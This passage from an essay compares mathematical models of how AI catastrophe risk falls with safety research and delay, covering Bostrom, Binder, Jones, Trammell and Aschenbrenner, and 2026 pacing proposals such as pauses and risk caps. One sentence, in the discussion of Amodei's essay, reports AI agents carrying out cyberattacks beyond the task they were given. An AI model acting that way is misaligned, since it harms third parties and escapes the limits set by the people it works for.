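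The assumption that knowledge cuts every hazard by the same proportion is doubtful. In Gan's baseline, what researchers learn from an early model protects just as well against a much stronger one and never goes out of date. He relaxes both assumptions in a separate exercise. A technique that halves the danger from today's models might do nothing against a system that can recognise and evade it, so the hazard at high capability might fall more slowly than the formula implies.

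### An S-curve

With an S-curve, specifically the logistic curve that Cook and Corlouer use, each unit of preparation multiplies the odds of catastrophe by the same factor:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,l\,(t - t_0)}},$$

where $l$ is the steepness and $t_0$ is the time at which the risk is 50 percent. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of avoiding it. A 75 percent risk means odds of 3, and a 40 percent risk means odds of $2/3$. The first year therefore multiplies the odds by $2/9$. The second year brings them to $4/27$, a probability of $4/31$, or 12.9 percent. The third brings them to $8/243$, which is 3.2 percent.

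The logistic curve fits a problem on which early work achieves little, later work achieves a lot, and the last doubts are hard to remove. For instance, a safety method may be useless until several of its parts work together. But the curve is also symmetric and steepest at exactly 50 percent, and there is no particular reason to expect either property.

A high starting risk makes the first year's reduction smaller here, whereas under exponential decay it makes it larger. If the same research, which multiplies the odds by $2/9$ each year, starts from a risk of 98 percent, it lowers the risk by 6 points in the first year, 21 in the second and 36 in the third. A modeller who considered only a one-year delay would conclude that it was hardly worth having, although a three-year delay would bring the risk down to 35 percent.

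### A risk floor

The forms above let research remove almost all of the risk, given enough time. A floor sets a limit:

$$P(t) = F + (P_0 - F)\,e^{-kt},$$

where $F$ is the floor and $k$ is the rate at which research removes the rest. With a floor of 30 percent, chosen only for illustration, research can remove 45 of the 75 points. After a year 10 of the 45 are left, so the year leaves $2/9$ of the removable part. After two years 2.2 points are left, for a total risk of 32.2 percent, and after three years the total is 30.5 percent. The second year removes less than 8 points, and the third less than 2.

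Two judgments can't determine a floor, because any floor below 40 percent fits both of them.

| Floor | Risk at 24 months | Risk at 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 23.8% | 16.4% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| 30% | 32.2% | 30.5% |

A third judgment is enough to determine one. If $P_{12}$ and $P_{24}$ are the risks after 12 and 24 months, then

$$F = \frac{P_0 P_{24} - P_{12}^2}{P_0 + P_{24} - 2P_{12}}.$$

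The formula gives a floor of 26 percent for a forecaster whose estimates are 75, 40 and 30 percent. For a forecaster whose estimates are 75, 40 and 17 percent, the floor is negative, so the formula doesn't describe that forecaster's beliefs.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a floor in a model where protection depends on money:

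$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}.$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything to reduce it, $x$ is spending per person, $N$ is the population and $\alpha$ is the effectiveness of spending. Spending can remove only a fraction $\varphi$ of the risk, so the risk cannot fall below $(1-\varphi)\delta_0$. Jones sets $\alpha$ through a more intuitive number, $\xi$, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. His baseline values are 1 percent for $\delta_0$ and one half for both $\varphi$ and $\xi$. The 1 percent is deliberately conservative, as Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

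Let $T$ be the number of years before the danger arrives. If society spends a share $s$ of GDP each year, the removable part of the risk is multiplied by $(1-\xi)^{sT}$. In the baseline, $T$ is 10 and the best spending rate is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. The table below holds that rate fixed and varies $T$. The last column sets $\varphi$ to 1, which removes the floor on the risk.

| Years before the danger arrives | Risk with Jones's floor | Risk without a floor |
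|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79% | 0.58% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 0.33% |
| 20 | 0.56% | 0.11% |

Moving the arrival date from 5 to 20 years away removes about 30 percent of the risk with the floor and 81 percent without it.

The floor also affects how much is worth spending on preparation. The best spending rate rises to 20.8 percent of GDP when Jones raises $\varphi$ to 0.8 and falls to 5.9 percent when he lowers it to 0.2. If $\varphi$ falls to a fifth of its baseline value, the best policy is to spend nothing. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs, including values of $\varphi$ spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average best rate was 8.1 percent of GDP, but the best rate was zero in 33 percent of the simulations. In those cases, the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

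A floor can represent either the belief that safety research cannot remove some of the danger, for example because a developer might ignore the results, or uncertainty about whether research works at all. In the example, a 30 percent floor is mathematically the same as a 40 percent chance that research achieves nothing and a 60 percent chance that it removes $7/9$ of the remaining risk each year. After 12 months, the risk would be 75 percent in the first case and about 17 percent in the second, for an average of 40 percent when weighted by their probabilities.

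If the floor comes from uncertainty, a year of research may show which case is true, so the decision about a second year can wait until then. If it comes from danger that research can't affect, a second year won't help much, whatever the first one shows.

### How far the five forms diverge

| Form | 6 months | 24 months | 36 months | Removed by the second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 57.5% | 5.0% | below zero | 35.0 points |
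| S-curve | 58.6% | 12.9% | 3.2% | 27.1 points |
| Hazard scaling | 56.9% | 17.2% | 6.7% | 22.8 points |
| Exponential decay | 54.8% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 18.7 points |
| Floor of 30% | 51.2% | 32.2% | 30.5% | 7.8 points |

At six months, which falls between the two judgments, the estimates are within about 7 points of one another. At 24 months they are 27 points apart. Someone completely confident in both judgments could still not know whether a second year of delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by 8 points or 35.

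The choice of curve matters less when the risk is low. Gan also runs a lower-risk case, in which the risk falls from 25 to 10 percent over the same 12 months. At 24 months, exponential decay then gives 4.0 percent, hazard scaling 3.8 percent and the S-curve 3.6 percent. A small probability, its cumulative hazard and its odds are nearly equal, so cutting one by a given proportion cuts the others by almost the same proportion. The straight line is still unrealistic because it reaches zero after 20 months, and a floor still makes a difference if it is a large part of the risk.

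### A problem of unknown difficulty

The five forms treat safety as something that improves gradually. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt instead assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty $D$, and that people solve it completely when their total work reaches $D$ and not at all before that. Progress is therefore a single jump, but the expected progress curve is smooth because nobody knows $D$. The model is meant for problems that need solving only once and resemble no familiar task, such as building an economic fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values.

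When people don't know even the order of magnitude of $D$, he proposes spreading belief evenly over its logarithm. If $x$ is the smallest plausible difficulty and $y$ is the largest, the chance that $z$ units of work are enough is

$$\frac{\ln(z/x)}{\ln(y/x)}.$$

Suppose a problem could take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance of having solved it is then one third after 100 researcher-years and two thirds after 1,000. Each doubling of the total adds about 10 percentage points, so each extra researcher-year adds less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt argues that someone who is very unsure how hard the problem is must have a fairly smooth and wide distribution, so an even spread is a reasonable approximation over the middle of the range. He doesn't claim that it matches anyone's beliefs exactly.

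If people can recognise a solution and haven't found one yet, they know that $D$ is larger than the work done so far. The chance that the next unit of work succeeds then rises from $1/(z\ln(y/x))$ to $1/(z\ln(y/z))$. After 100 researcher-years in the example, it rises from 0.14 to 0.22 percent. In AI safety, people might not recognise a solution, because they may be unable to tell whether a method that controls present systems would control a far more capable one.

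With even less information, Cotton-Barratt uses a Pareto distribution, under which the chance of success from the next unit is $\alpha/z$ for some constant $\alpha$. He points out that this implies every problem can eventually be solved, although some may be impossible. To allow for that possibility, a modeller should add a floor to the probability of catastrophe.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) makes the quality of the approaches uncertain as well. An agent thinks of approaches without knowing which are good and divides a fixed amount of effort among them. Only effort on a good approach can bring success, so a long period without success could mean either that the problem is hard or that the agent has been working on bad approaches.

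The logarithm can fit the example too, but it needs one more input, the amount of work already done. Measuring past work in months at the present rate and calling it $z_0$, the curve through both judgments is

$$P(t) = 0.75 - 0.35\,\frac{\ln(1 + t/z_0)}{\ln(1 + 12/z_0)}.$$

| Past work, at the present rate | Risk at 24 months | Risk at 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 31% | 26% |
| 6 months | 24% | 13% |
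| 1 year | 20% | 5% |
| 5 years | 10% | below zero |

When there is little past work, the first year multiplies the total many times and the second increases it by a much smaller factor, so at 24 months the curve gives nearly the same risk as a 30 percent floor. When there is a lot of past work, each new month adds little to the total and the curve is almost a straight line. A field that has always grown by 20 percent a year has accumulated about five years of work at its current rate.

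The logarithm also shows how much confidence the two judgments require. Cotton-Barratt suggests, as a rough test, that someone very unsure of a problem's difficulty should assign no more than 30 percent probability to any tenfold range of difficulty. Under that test, lowering the risk by 35 percentage points takes at least a 15-fold increase in total work. If the field has already done five years of work, the extra year would have to add about 68 years' worth at the present rate. Someone who believes that a year's delay would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent must therefore either have a fairly definite idea of how hard the problem is or expect research to be far more productive that year, perhaps because AI systems do most of it.

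There is also a case here for McAleese's straight-line fall in risk. If total work grows by a constant percentage each year, its logarithm grows by a constant amount, and so does the chance of success. His critic allowed for this exception. If possible difficulty spans a thousandfold range, the risk falls by 2.6 percentage points a year when work grows by 20 percent a year, and by one point, which is McAleese's figure, when it grows by 7 percent. The decline stays linear only while work keeps growing at a constant rate, and it ends when total work reaches $y$.

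The argument fails when people know something definite about the problem. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with an unknown part and a predictable part of difficulty 1,000. Nobody can finish it with less than 1,000 units of work, so the chance of success is zero below that amount. Conversely, if people know a slow method that will certainly work after 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps to 100 percent at that point. If making an AI system safe required an inspection that took two years whatever else happened, an extra year would achieve almost nothing by itself.

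Safety research may also consist of many problems with separate solutions. In a follow-up, Cotton-Barratt extends his argument from one problem to a whole field and again expects roughly logarithmic returns. A later post, *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, derives an isoelastic curve from the assumption that opportunities follow a Pareto distribution. It mentions that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, used a curve of this type to model the returns to money given through the charity evaluator GiveWell. On that curve, doubling total spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 23 percent, compared with 50 percent on a logarithmic curve. Nobody has shown which curve is closer to the returns on safety research.

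### Signs of a badly chosen form

The most obvious sign is a risk below zero. In the example, the line falls below zero after 26 months, and the logarithm with five years of past work does so after 29. Replacing the negative numbers with zero doesn't solve the problem, because the model then implies that a catastrophe is impossible, which a forecaster who put the risk at 75 percent two years earlier is unlikely to believe. The modeller should either change the form or use it only for shorter delays.

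Another sign is that every delay looks worthwhile, or none does. The table shows how many percentage points particular months remove.

| Form | Month 1 | Month 13 | Month 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| S-curve | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Hazard scaling | 2.9 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Exponential decay | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Floor of 30% | 5.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

Suppose each month of waiting is as bad as adding a fixed number of percentage points of risk. If that number is 2.8, a modeller who assumes that risk falls in a straight line will want to wait more than two years, until the risk has almost gone, but if it is 3, the same modeller won't want to wait at all. This jump comes from the shape of the line. McAleese departs from the straight line for very long delays, saying that if alignment research has diminishing returns, the yearly reduction in AI risk will at some point fall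 below the risk from other dangerous technologies.

The other forms can also produce extreme answers, usually when the starting risk is very high or research can remove very little of it. If risk starts at 99 percent, the first delays look extremely valuable under exponential decay but almost worthless under an S-curve. If the risk has a floor just below its starting level, no delay or spending seems worthwhile, as in the one-third of Jones's simulations where the best spending rate was zero. Bostrom's exponential model favours never launching when the starting risk is extremely high and safety work makes negligible progress.

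Before using any of these answers, a modeller can ask the forecaster who supplied the original two judgments to estimate the risk after 24 months. In the example, an estimate near 5 percent favours the line, one near 30 percent favours a floor, and one between 13 and 21 percent is consistent with the S-curve, hazard scaling and exponential decay. Asking about a much higher starting risk helps to distinguish those three. If research that lowers a 2 percent risk to 1 percent were applied to a 99 percent risk, exponential decay would give a risk of about 50 percent, hazard scaling about 90 percent and the S-curve about 98 percent.

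## Counting the danger that accumulates while waiting

If nothing were lost by waiting, the best policy would be to wait until the risk stopped falling. But people die during a delay, other catastrophes can happen, and the benefits of powerful AI come later. In a model that includes any of these losses, the best launch date is when another year of safety work no longer reduces the risk enough to justify that year's losses.

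The models below all assume that launching today carries a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and that each year of research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements. With exponential decay, $P(t) = p_0\,e^{-rt}$, they give $p_0 = 0.5$ and $r = 0.0513$.

### Other catastrophes as the cost

The simplest cost to add is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. Binder built a model around this cost in 2021, and Bostrom describes it as minimalist. Humanity faces a constant background extinction rate $b$ from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. It can build a superintelligent system whenever it chooses. If the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intended, humanity is permanently safe, and if not, humanity dies out. The only aim is to maximise the chance of the good ending:

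$$W(t) = e^{-bt}\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr).$$

The first factor is the chance of reaching year $t$ without a disaster, and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second. Differentiating shows that $W$ keeps rising as long as

$$\frac{-P'(t)}{1-P(t)} > b.$$

The left side is the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch. If that chance is 80 percent and another year would raise it to 81, the gain is 1.25 percent, so the year is worth waiting for if the background risk is lower than that. Launch is best when the two are equal. With exponential progress, this happens when the risk has fallen to

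$$P^* = \frac{b}{b+r}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0}{P^*}.$$

With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, $P^*$ is $0.001/0.0523$, or 1.9 percent, which takes 63.6 years to reach. Humanity then has a 94 percent chance of surviving the wait and a 98 percent chance of a safe launch, which gives it a 92 percent chance of surviving both, compared with 50 percent if it launches today.

A higher starting risk lengthens the wait but doesn't change the risk at launch. Starting from 99 percent instead of 50 adds only 13 years. A constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity, so launching at some point is better than never launching, however dangerous the system is. The wait also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how fast research goes. If the starting risk is 50 percent, launching today succeeds half the time, so no wait is worthwhile once the chance of surviving it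 drops below one half. At a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, that takes 693 years.

The stopping rule is based only on the next moment, so it can give the wrong answer when progress is uneven. If safety depended on a two-year inspection, the rule would favour launching at once, even though waiting for the inspection might be much better.

The rule also shows how actors who share the same estimate of AI risk can disagree about when to launch. A government that puts its own chance of destruction in a war at 1 percent a year would accept a 16 percent risk and launch after about 22 years. Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques could increase the danger to humanity by making a launch attractive to such a government while it is still far too risky for everyone else. But with steady progress, the risk would soon have fallen to 16 percent anyway. The concern is greater if something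 else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the government in the meantime.

### The deaths of living people as the cost

Bostrom instead asks which launch date gives people alive today the most expected years of life. In his model, they die at a constant rate of $m_0 = 1/40$ a year before launch, which would give them an average of 40 more years without a launch. After a successful launch, he assumes, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, $m_1 = 1/1400$ a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone.

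If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives more expected years of life whenever $(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$, where $x$ is the risk of catastrophe, 1400 is life expectancy in years if the launch succeeds, and 40 is life expectancy without a launch. This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If success would raise life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit is about 33 percent.

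A choice of date brings in the benefit of waiting. Expected years of life are

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term counts the years that people live before launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch, the chance that it goes well and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by $m_1$ gives

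$$m_1 + rP = m_0(1-P).$$

The left side is the gain from waiting a little longer, which consists of the extra time lived before launch and the fall in launch risk. The right side is the loss from people who die just before a launch that would have saved them. Solving for $P$ gives

$$P^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}.$$

With the shared starting point, $P^* = 0.0243/0.0763$, or 31.8 percent, and the wait is 8.8 years. If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

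### Why one answer is 9 years and the other 64

Both calculations use the same safety model, so their results differ only because they count different things as losses. If $m_1 = 0$, meaning that life after a successful launch has no natural end, Bostrom's condition becomes $P^* = m_0/(m_0+r)$. This is Binder's formula with the death rate of individuals (2.5 percent a year) in place of the extinction rate of the species (0.1 percent a year).

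| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that humanity gets through | Expected years for a person alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50% | 50% | 700 |
| After 8.8 years | 32% | 68% | 774 |
| After 63.6 years | 1.9% | 92% | 312 |

The 64-year wait adds 24 percentage points to humanity's chances compared with the 9-year wait. It also cuts the average expected lifespan of people alive today by more than half, and only a fifth of them are still alive at launch. The disagreement is over whether to judge a wait by humanity's chances or by its effect on people alive today, and better estimates of AI risk wouldn't settle it.

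The two standards also respond differently to the speed of safety research.

| Risk removed each year | Counting deaths of living people: wait (risk at launch) | Counting extinction: wait (risk at launch) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none (50%) | 117 years (4.7%) |
| 5% | 8.8 years (32%) | 64 years (1.9%) |
| 10% | 9.4 years (19%) | 38 years (0.9%) |
| 20% | 7.3 years (10%) | 21 years (0.4%) |
| 50% | 3.9 years (3%) | 8 years (0.1%) |

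Bostrom points out that very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done. In the extinction column, slower research means a longer wait throughout this range. Pessimism about safety research is therefore a reason to launch sooner if deaths during the wait count, but to wait longer if only extinction does.

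### How the inputs move Bostrom's date

| Change to the basic case | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Life after launch has no natural end | 8.2 years | 33% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 5.7 years | 37% |
| A person with 60 years left | 14.7 years | 23% |
| A person with 20 years left | 0.5 years | 49% |
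| Death rate of 1% a year before launch | 23.3 years | 15% |
| Death rate of 0.25% a year before launch | 52.9 years | 3% |

The 1,400-year lifespan matters much less than it seems to. One reader objected that the number was arbitrary and that choosing a million years would make immediate launch best for nearly all inputs. The second row shows that in this case even an unlimited lifespan shortens the wait by only about half a year. Once the lifespan to be gained is very long, the aim becomes to maximise the chance of surviving to gain it, and lengthening it further has little effect.

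A discount rate, which makes later years count for less, lengthens the optimal wait because most of the benefit of launching lies far in the future. If life after launch were enormously better than life now, discounting would instead make immediate launch best, since an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the improvement. Bostrom also models each extra year of life as worth less than the one before, which makes the optimal waits somewhat longer.

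The death rate matters much more, and the constant 2.5 percent describes it poorly. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. This is compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because most people are young and most deaths come late in life. But the stopping condition depends on the death rate at the time of launch, not on average remaining life. Over an 8.8-year wait, a fifth of the people alive today would die at the constant rate, compared with about 7 percent at 170,000 deaths a day. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. If it has reached 1 percent a year at launch, the best wait is about 23 years and the risk at launch is 15 percent. Bostrom concludes that the best wait is typically a single-digit number of years unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. At a 50 percent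 starting risk, that conclusion depends partly on the assumption of a constant 2.5 percent death rate.

The last row matters if medicine improves without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that if people expected an imminent 90 percent drop in the rate of age-related decline, waiting about 50 years might make sense. Several readers thought he should have built the chance of such a breakthrough into the main analysis, because his argument rests on deaths from ageing and so depends on how likely people are to prevent them another way.

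The best launch date also depends on a person's life expectancy, and Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. One exception is the view that a life of about 70 years is complete, so little is lost when someone dies after that age. This view gives more weight to the young, who have more to lose from a failed launch, and leads to a much longer wait. Bostrom rejects it. He thinks people place little value on extra years in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might remove.

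### The dispute over counting only existing people

Bostrom calls his standard person-affecting, meaning it considers the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal standard also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom notes, referring to his 2003 work, that even very long delays can be worthwhile under the impersonal standard if they lower existential risk.

He restricts the analysis to the person-affecting standard partly because a complete analysis may be infeasible, so he considers one standard at a time and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He told readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting standard all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, since they spend far more on amenities for the living than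 on preventing climate change.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom rejects the standard and objects to publishing this half of the analysis first. He thinks Bostrom could answer any complaint about recklessness by saying that he was only working out where one view leads, but that the paper might still persuade policymakers to hurry. Bostrom's paper says that its analysis implies no particular policy, but it also offers a slogan in favour of moving quickly towards AGI and pausing briefly before deployment.

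Haggstrom also objects that the models count well-being and ignore most of what people prefer. He guesses, without survey evidence, that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. Others cite falling birth rates and weak climate policy as evidence that people care mainly about those already alive. One critic replied that people plan centuries ahead when they make rules for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

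Bostrom does consider care for other people. An old person might accept a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person an earlier one for a parent's, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out. Haggstrom, who also cares about future generations, observes that this counts only affection for people already alive.

A separate problem is that, in Bostrom's model, a launch is justified if it raises average life expectancy, whether or not the people at risk have agreed to it. Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

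Another objection concerned a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk of catastrophe to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so a 32 percent chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 32 percent of people. One reader argued that nearly everyone would find it horrible to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is worse still, because the survivors of a partial killing could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people at random may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the expected outcomes match, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes. The first answer depends on a moral distinction between killing people and exposing them to risk that the model does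 not include.

A small concern for later generations delays the launch considerably. If people alive today would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for those generations, then in the basic case they could wait about 22 years instead of 9, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 16 percent. They could wait this long because $E(t)$ is fairly flat near its peak, so launching well after the best date shortens their expected lifespan relatively little.

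### Lost economic growth as the cost

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his model, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The total risk grows the longer the AI runs, and the model gives society no way to use a delay to make the AI safer.

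A simplified version shows what decides the stopping date. While the AI runs, consumption $c$ grows at rate $g$ and humanity dies out at rate $\delta$. After the AI is switched off, consumption stays constant and the danger ends. If $u(c)$ is the well-being that consumption gives, the planner should stop when

$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}.$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If growth is 10 percent a year and the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Suppose it is worth five at the start, which is close to one estimate for the United States in 2019. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner runs the AI for 50 years and accepts a 39 percent chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that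 the benefit of another dollar falls inversely with the square of consumption, the planner stops after 6 years and accepts a 6 percent chance, even though the growth rate and annual risk are the same.

Bostrom reports that Jones's results are similarly sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that the planner accepts a much higher total risk if AI lowers death rates. The second finding connects Jones's model to Bostrom's. For a rich society, more consumption adds little, but more years of life are still worth a lot.

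Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds growth without AI and lets society make AI safer by pausing or by investing in safety. A coding error made the original calculation of the best pause stop at a local optimum instead of the global one. A correction in August 2025 showed that pausing is best in some cases.

### When moving faster lowers the total risk

In Binder's model, the background danger lasts until superintelligence ends it, which makes that danger a reason to launch. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extend this reasoning to technology as a whole. Let $A$ be the overall level of technology and $\lambda(A)$ the yearly hazard rate at that level. The cumulative hazard over all future time is

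$$H = \int_0^\infty \lambda(A_t)\,dt = \int_{A_0}^\infty \frac{\lambda(A)}{\dot A}\,dA.$$

The second form adds up the danger across levels of technology. $\dot A$ is the speed of progress, and since it is in the denominator, passing through any level twice as fast halves the state risk there. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year until technology reaches a level that makes the world safe, which would take 100 years at the present speed. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.5 percent, or 4.9 percent at double the speed. If progress stopped before the safe level, the hazard would continue forever and the chance of catastrophe would approach 100 percent.

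The argument requires the hazard to fall fast enough at high levels of technology for the cumulative hazard to be finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore conclude that acceleration either lowers the total risk or makes no difference, even if it raises the danger in the short run.

They show that this can fail when safety improves on a fixed schedule, whatever happens to technology. In their example, the hazard is technology multiplied by a factor that falls as $(1+t)^{-2}$. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity has a 14 percent chance of surviving. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the cumulative hazard is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. This case resembles the models in which safety depends on calendar time, such as McAleese's, because faster progress leaves less time for safety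 to improve.

They don't think safety has to follow its own schedule, because richer societies can afford more of it. In their main model, the hazard rate is

$$\lambda = \bar\lambda\,A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},$$

where $x$ is the share of possible consumption that society keeps after paying for safety. Technology makes the world more dangerous, at a rate set by $\alpha$, and sacrifices make it safer, at a rate set by $\beta$. At first people are poor and accept the danger. Later, more consumption adds little to their well-being and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Under the best policy the hazard rises and then falls, which the two call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a curve in economics that rises and falls with income.

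In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if the benefit of extra consumption shrinks fast enough ($\gamma > 1$). If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, even the best policy only postpones the catastrophe. In an illustrative case, $\gamma$ is 1.5 and the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of long-term survival from today is then about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology removes 0.011 of cumulative hazard and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the gains from safety research in the other models.

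Step risk changes the conclusion because it depends on how many advances society makes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the speed of progress as $\dot A^{\zeta}$. With no change in safety spending, doubling the speed through a range of technology multiplies the total risk in that range by $2^{\zeta-1}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, as Jones implicitly assumes, speed makes no difference. If $\zeta$ is 1.5, for example because hurried developers make more mistakes, doubling the speed raises the risk by 41 percent. If it is 0.5, the risk falls by 29 percent. Stopping progress altogether is safest whenever $\zeta$ is above zero and there is no state risk.

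Good policy makes it easier for acceleration to lower step risk. Once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as $\zeta$ is below $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$. This limit is 5 in the illustration, where $\beta$ is 2. It is this high partly because the model assumes that one safety measure can cover several experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does but protective equipment in each laboratory doesn't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that this part of their model is not a thorough study of step risk.

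They also assume that governments choose the best safety policy, though they cite work arguing that real policy is far from it. Their result applies to speeding up all technology equally, so it doesn't cover delaying AI while vaccines and disease monitoring advance. They accept that discouraging a dangerous technology while supporting protective ones may lower risk more than changing the pace of all research. A long delay to AI alone can still create dangers, such as a stockpile of computing power that makes later progress more abrupt, or the spread of dangerous models to ordinary computers.

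## Limiting monthly risk and total delay by regulation

A regulator who wants companies to slow down has to decide how much risk to allow each month and how long the country can wait. Several people close to the industry proposed such limits in 2026, and the economist Li Gan built a model to find out whether a regulator could stay within both limits at once. In his papers, which are preprints from November 2026, he works out what follows from other people's judgments about risk.

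### The pacing proposals

The AI Futures Project published four options for the United States in August 2026, after what it says was most of a week's work. Three target compute (the chips and data centres that companies use to build and run AI), and the fourth targets risk directly.

- **Pause.** Companies stop improving their most capable models for a while, for example because they must spend all their compute on serving customers.
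- **Minimum shares.** Companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research.
- **Age limit.** Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **Risk cap.** Outside assessors with the access of an employee estimate the danger each company creates, and the government caps it, for example at 1 percent existential risk a month.

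The project considers the risk cap the best rule and the hardest to run well. It would start with the pause, because a government could impose that with almost no preparation, and work towards the cap. It would choose either the minimum shares or the age limit, not both. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish whatever they did under their safety allowance. A company that used the allowance for capability work would then be giving the results to its competitors.

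The 1 percent cap comes from the project's worked example, in which the cap lowers the risk from 75 to about 40 percent with three leading companies. A 40 percent risk is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent a month for each company over the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff. But the cap is supposed to lengthen the takeoff, and over 30 months the same cumulative hazard allows each company only 0.57 percent a month. The project itself calls its threshold enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

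Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a less numerical case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing disasters can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond the task OpenAI gave them. He proposes outside evaluators who work permanently inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination between governments. He expects an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models.

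*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) argues that the size of the risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make them very small. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible to get one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful companies can make AI turn out well.

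Much of this disagreement is about safety productivity. A year's lead is enough for a country to do the research alone if a year of it removes most of the danger, but not if it removes little.

### Gan's takeoff model

Gan models one leading lab during the takeoff period. Its compute $K$ doubles every six months, whatever the regulator does. The lab divides all of it among capability research (share $x$), safety research ($s$) and customers ($i$). At full speed, these shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent.

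Capability $F$ runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. It rises at the rate

$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{1/2}.$$

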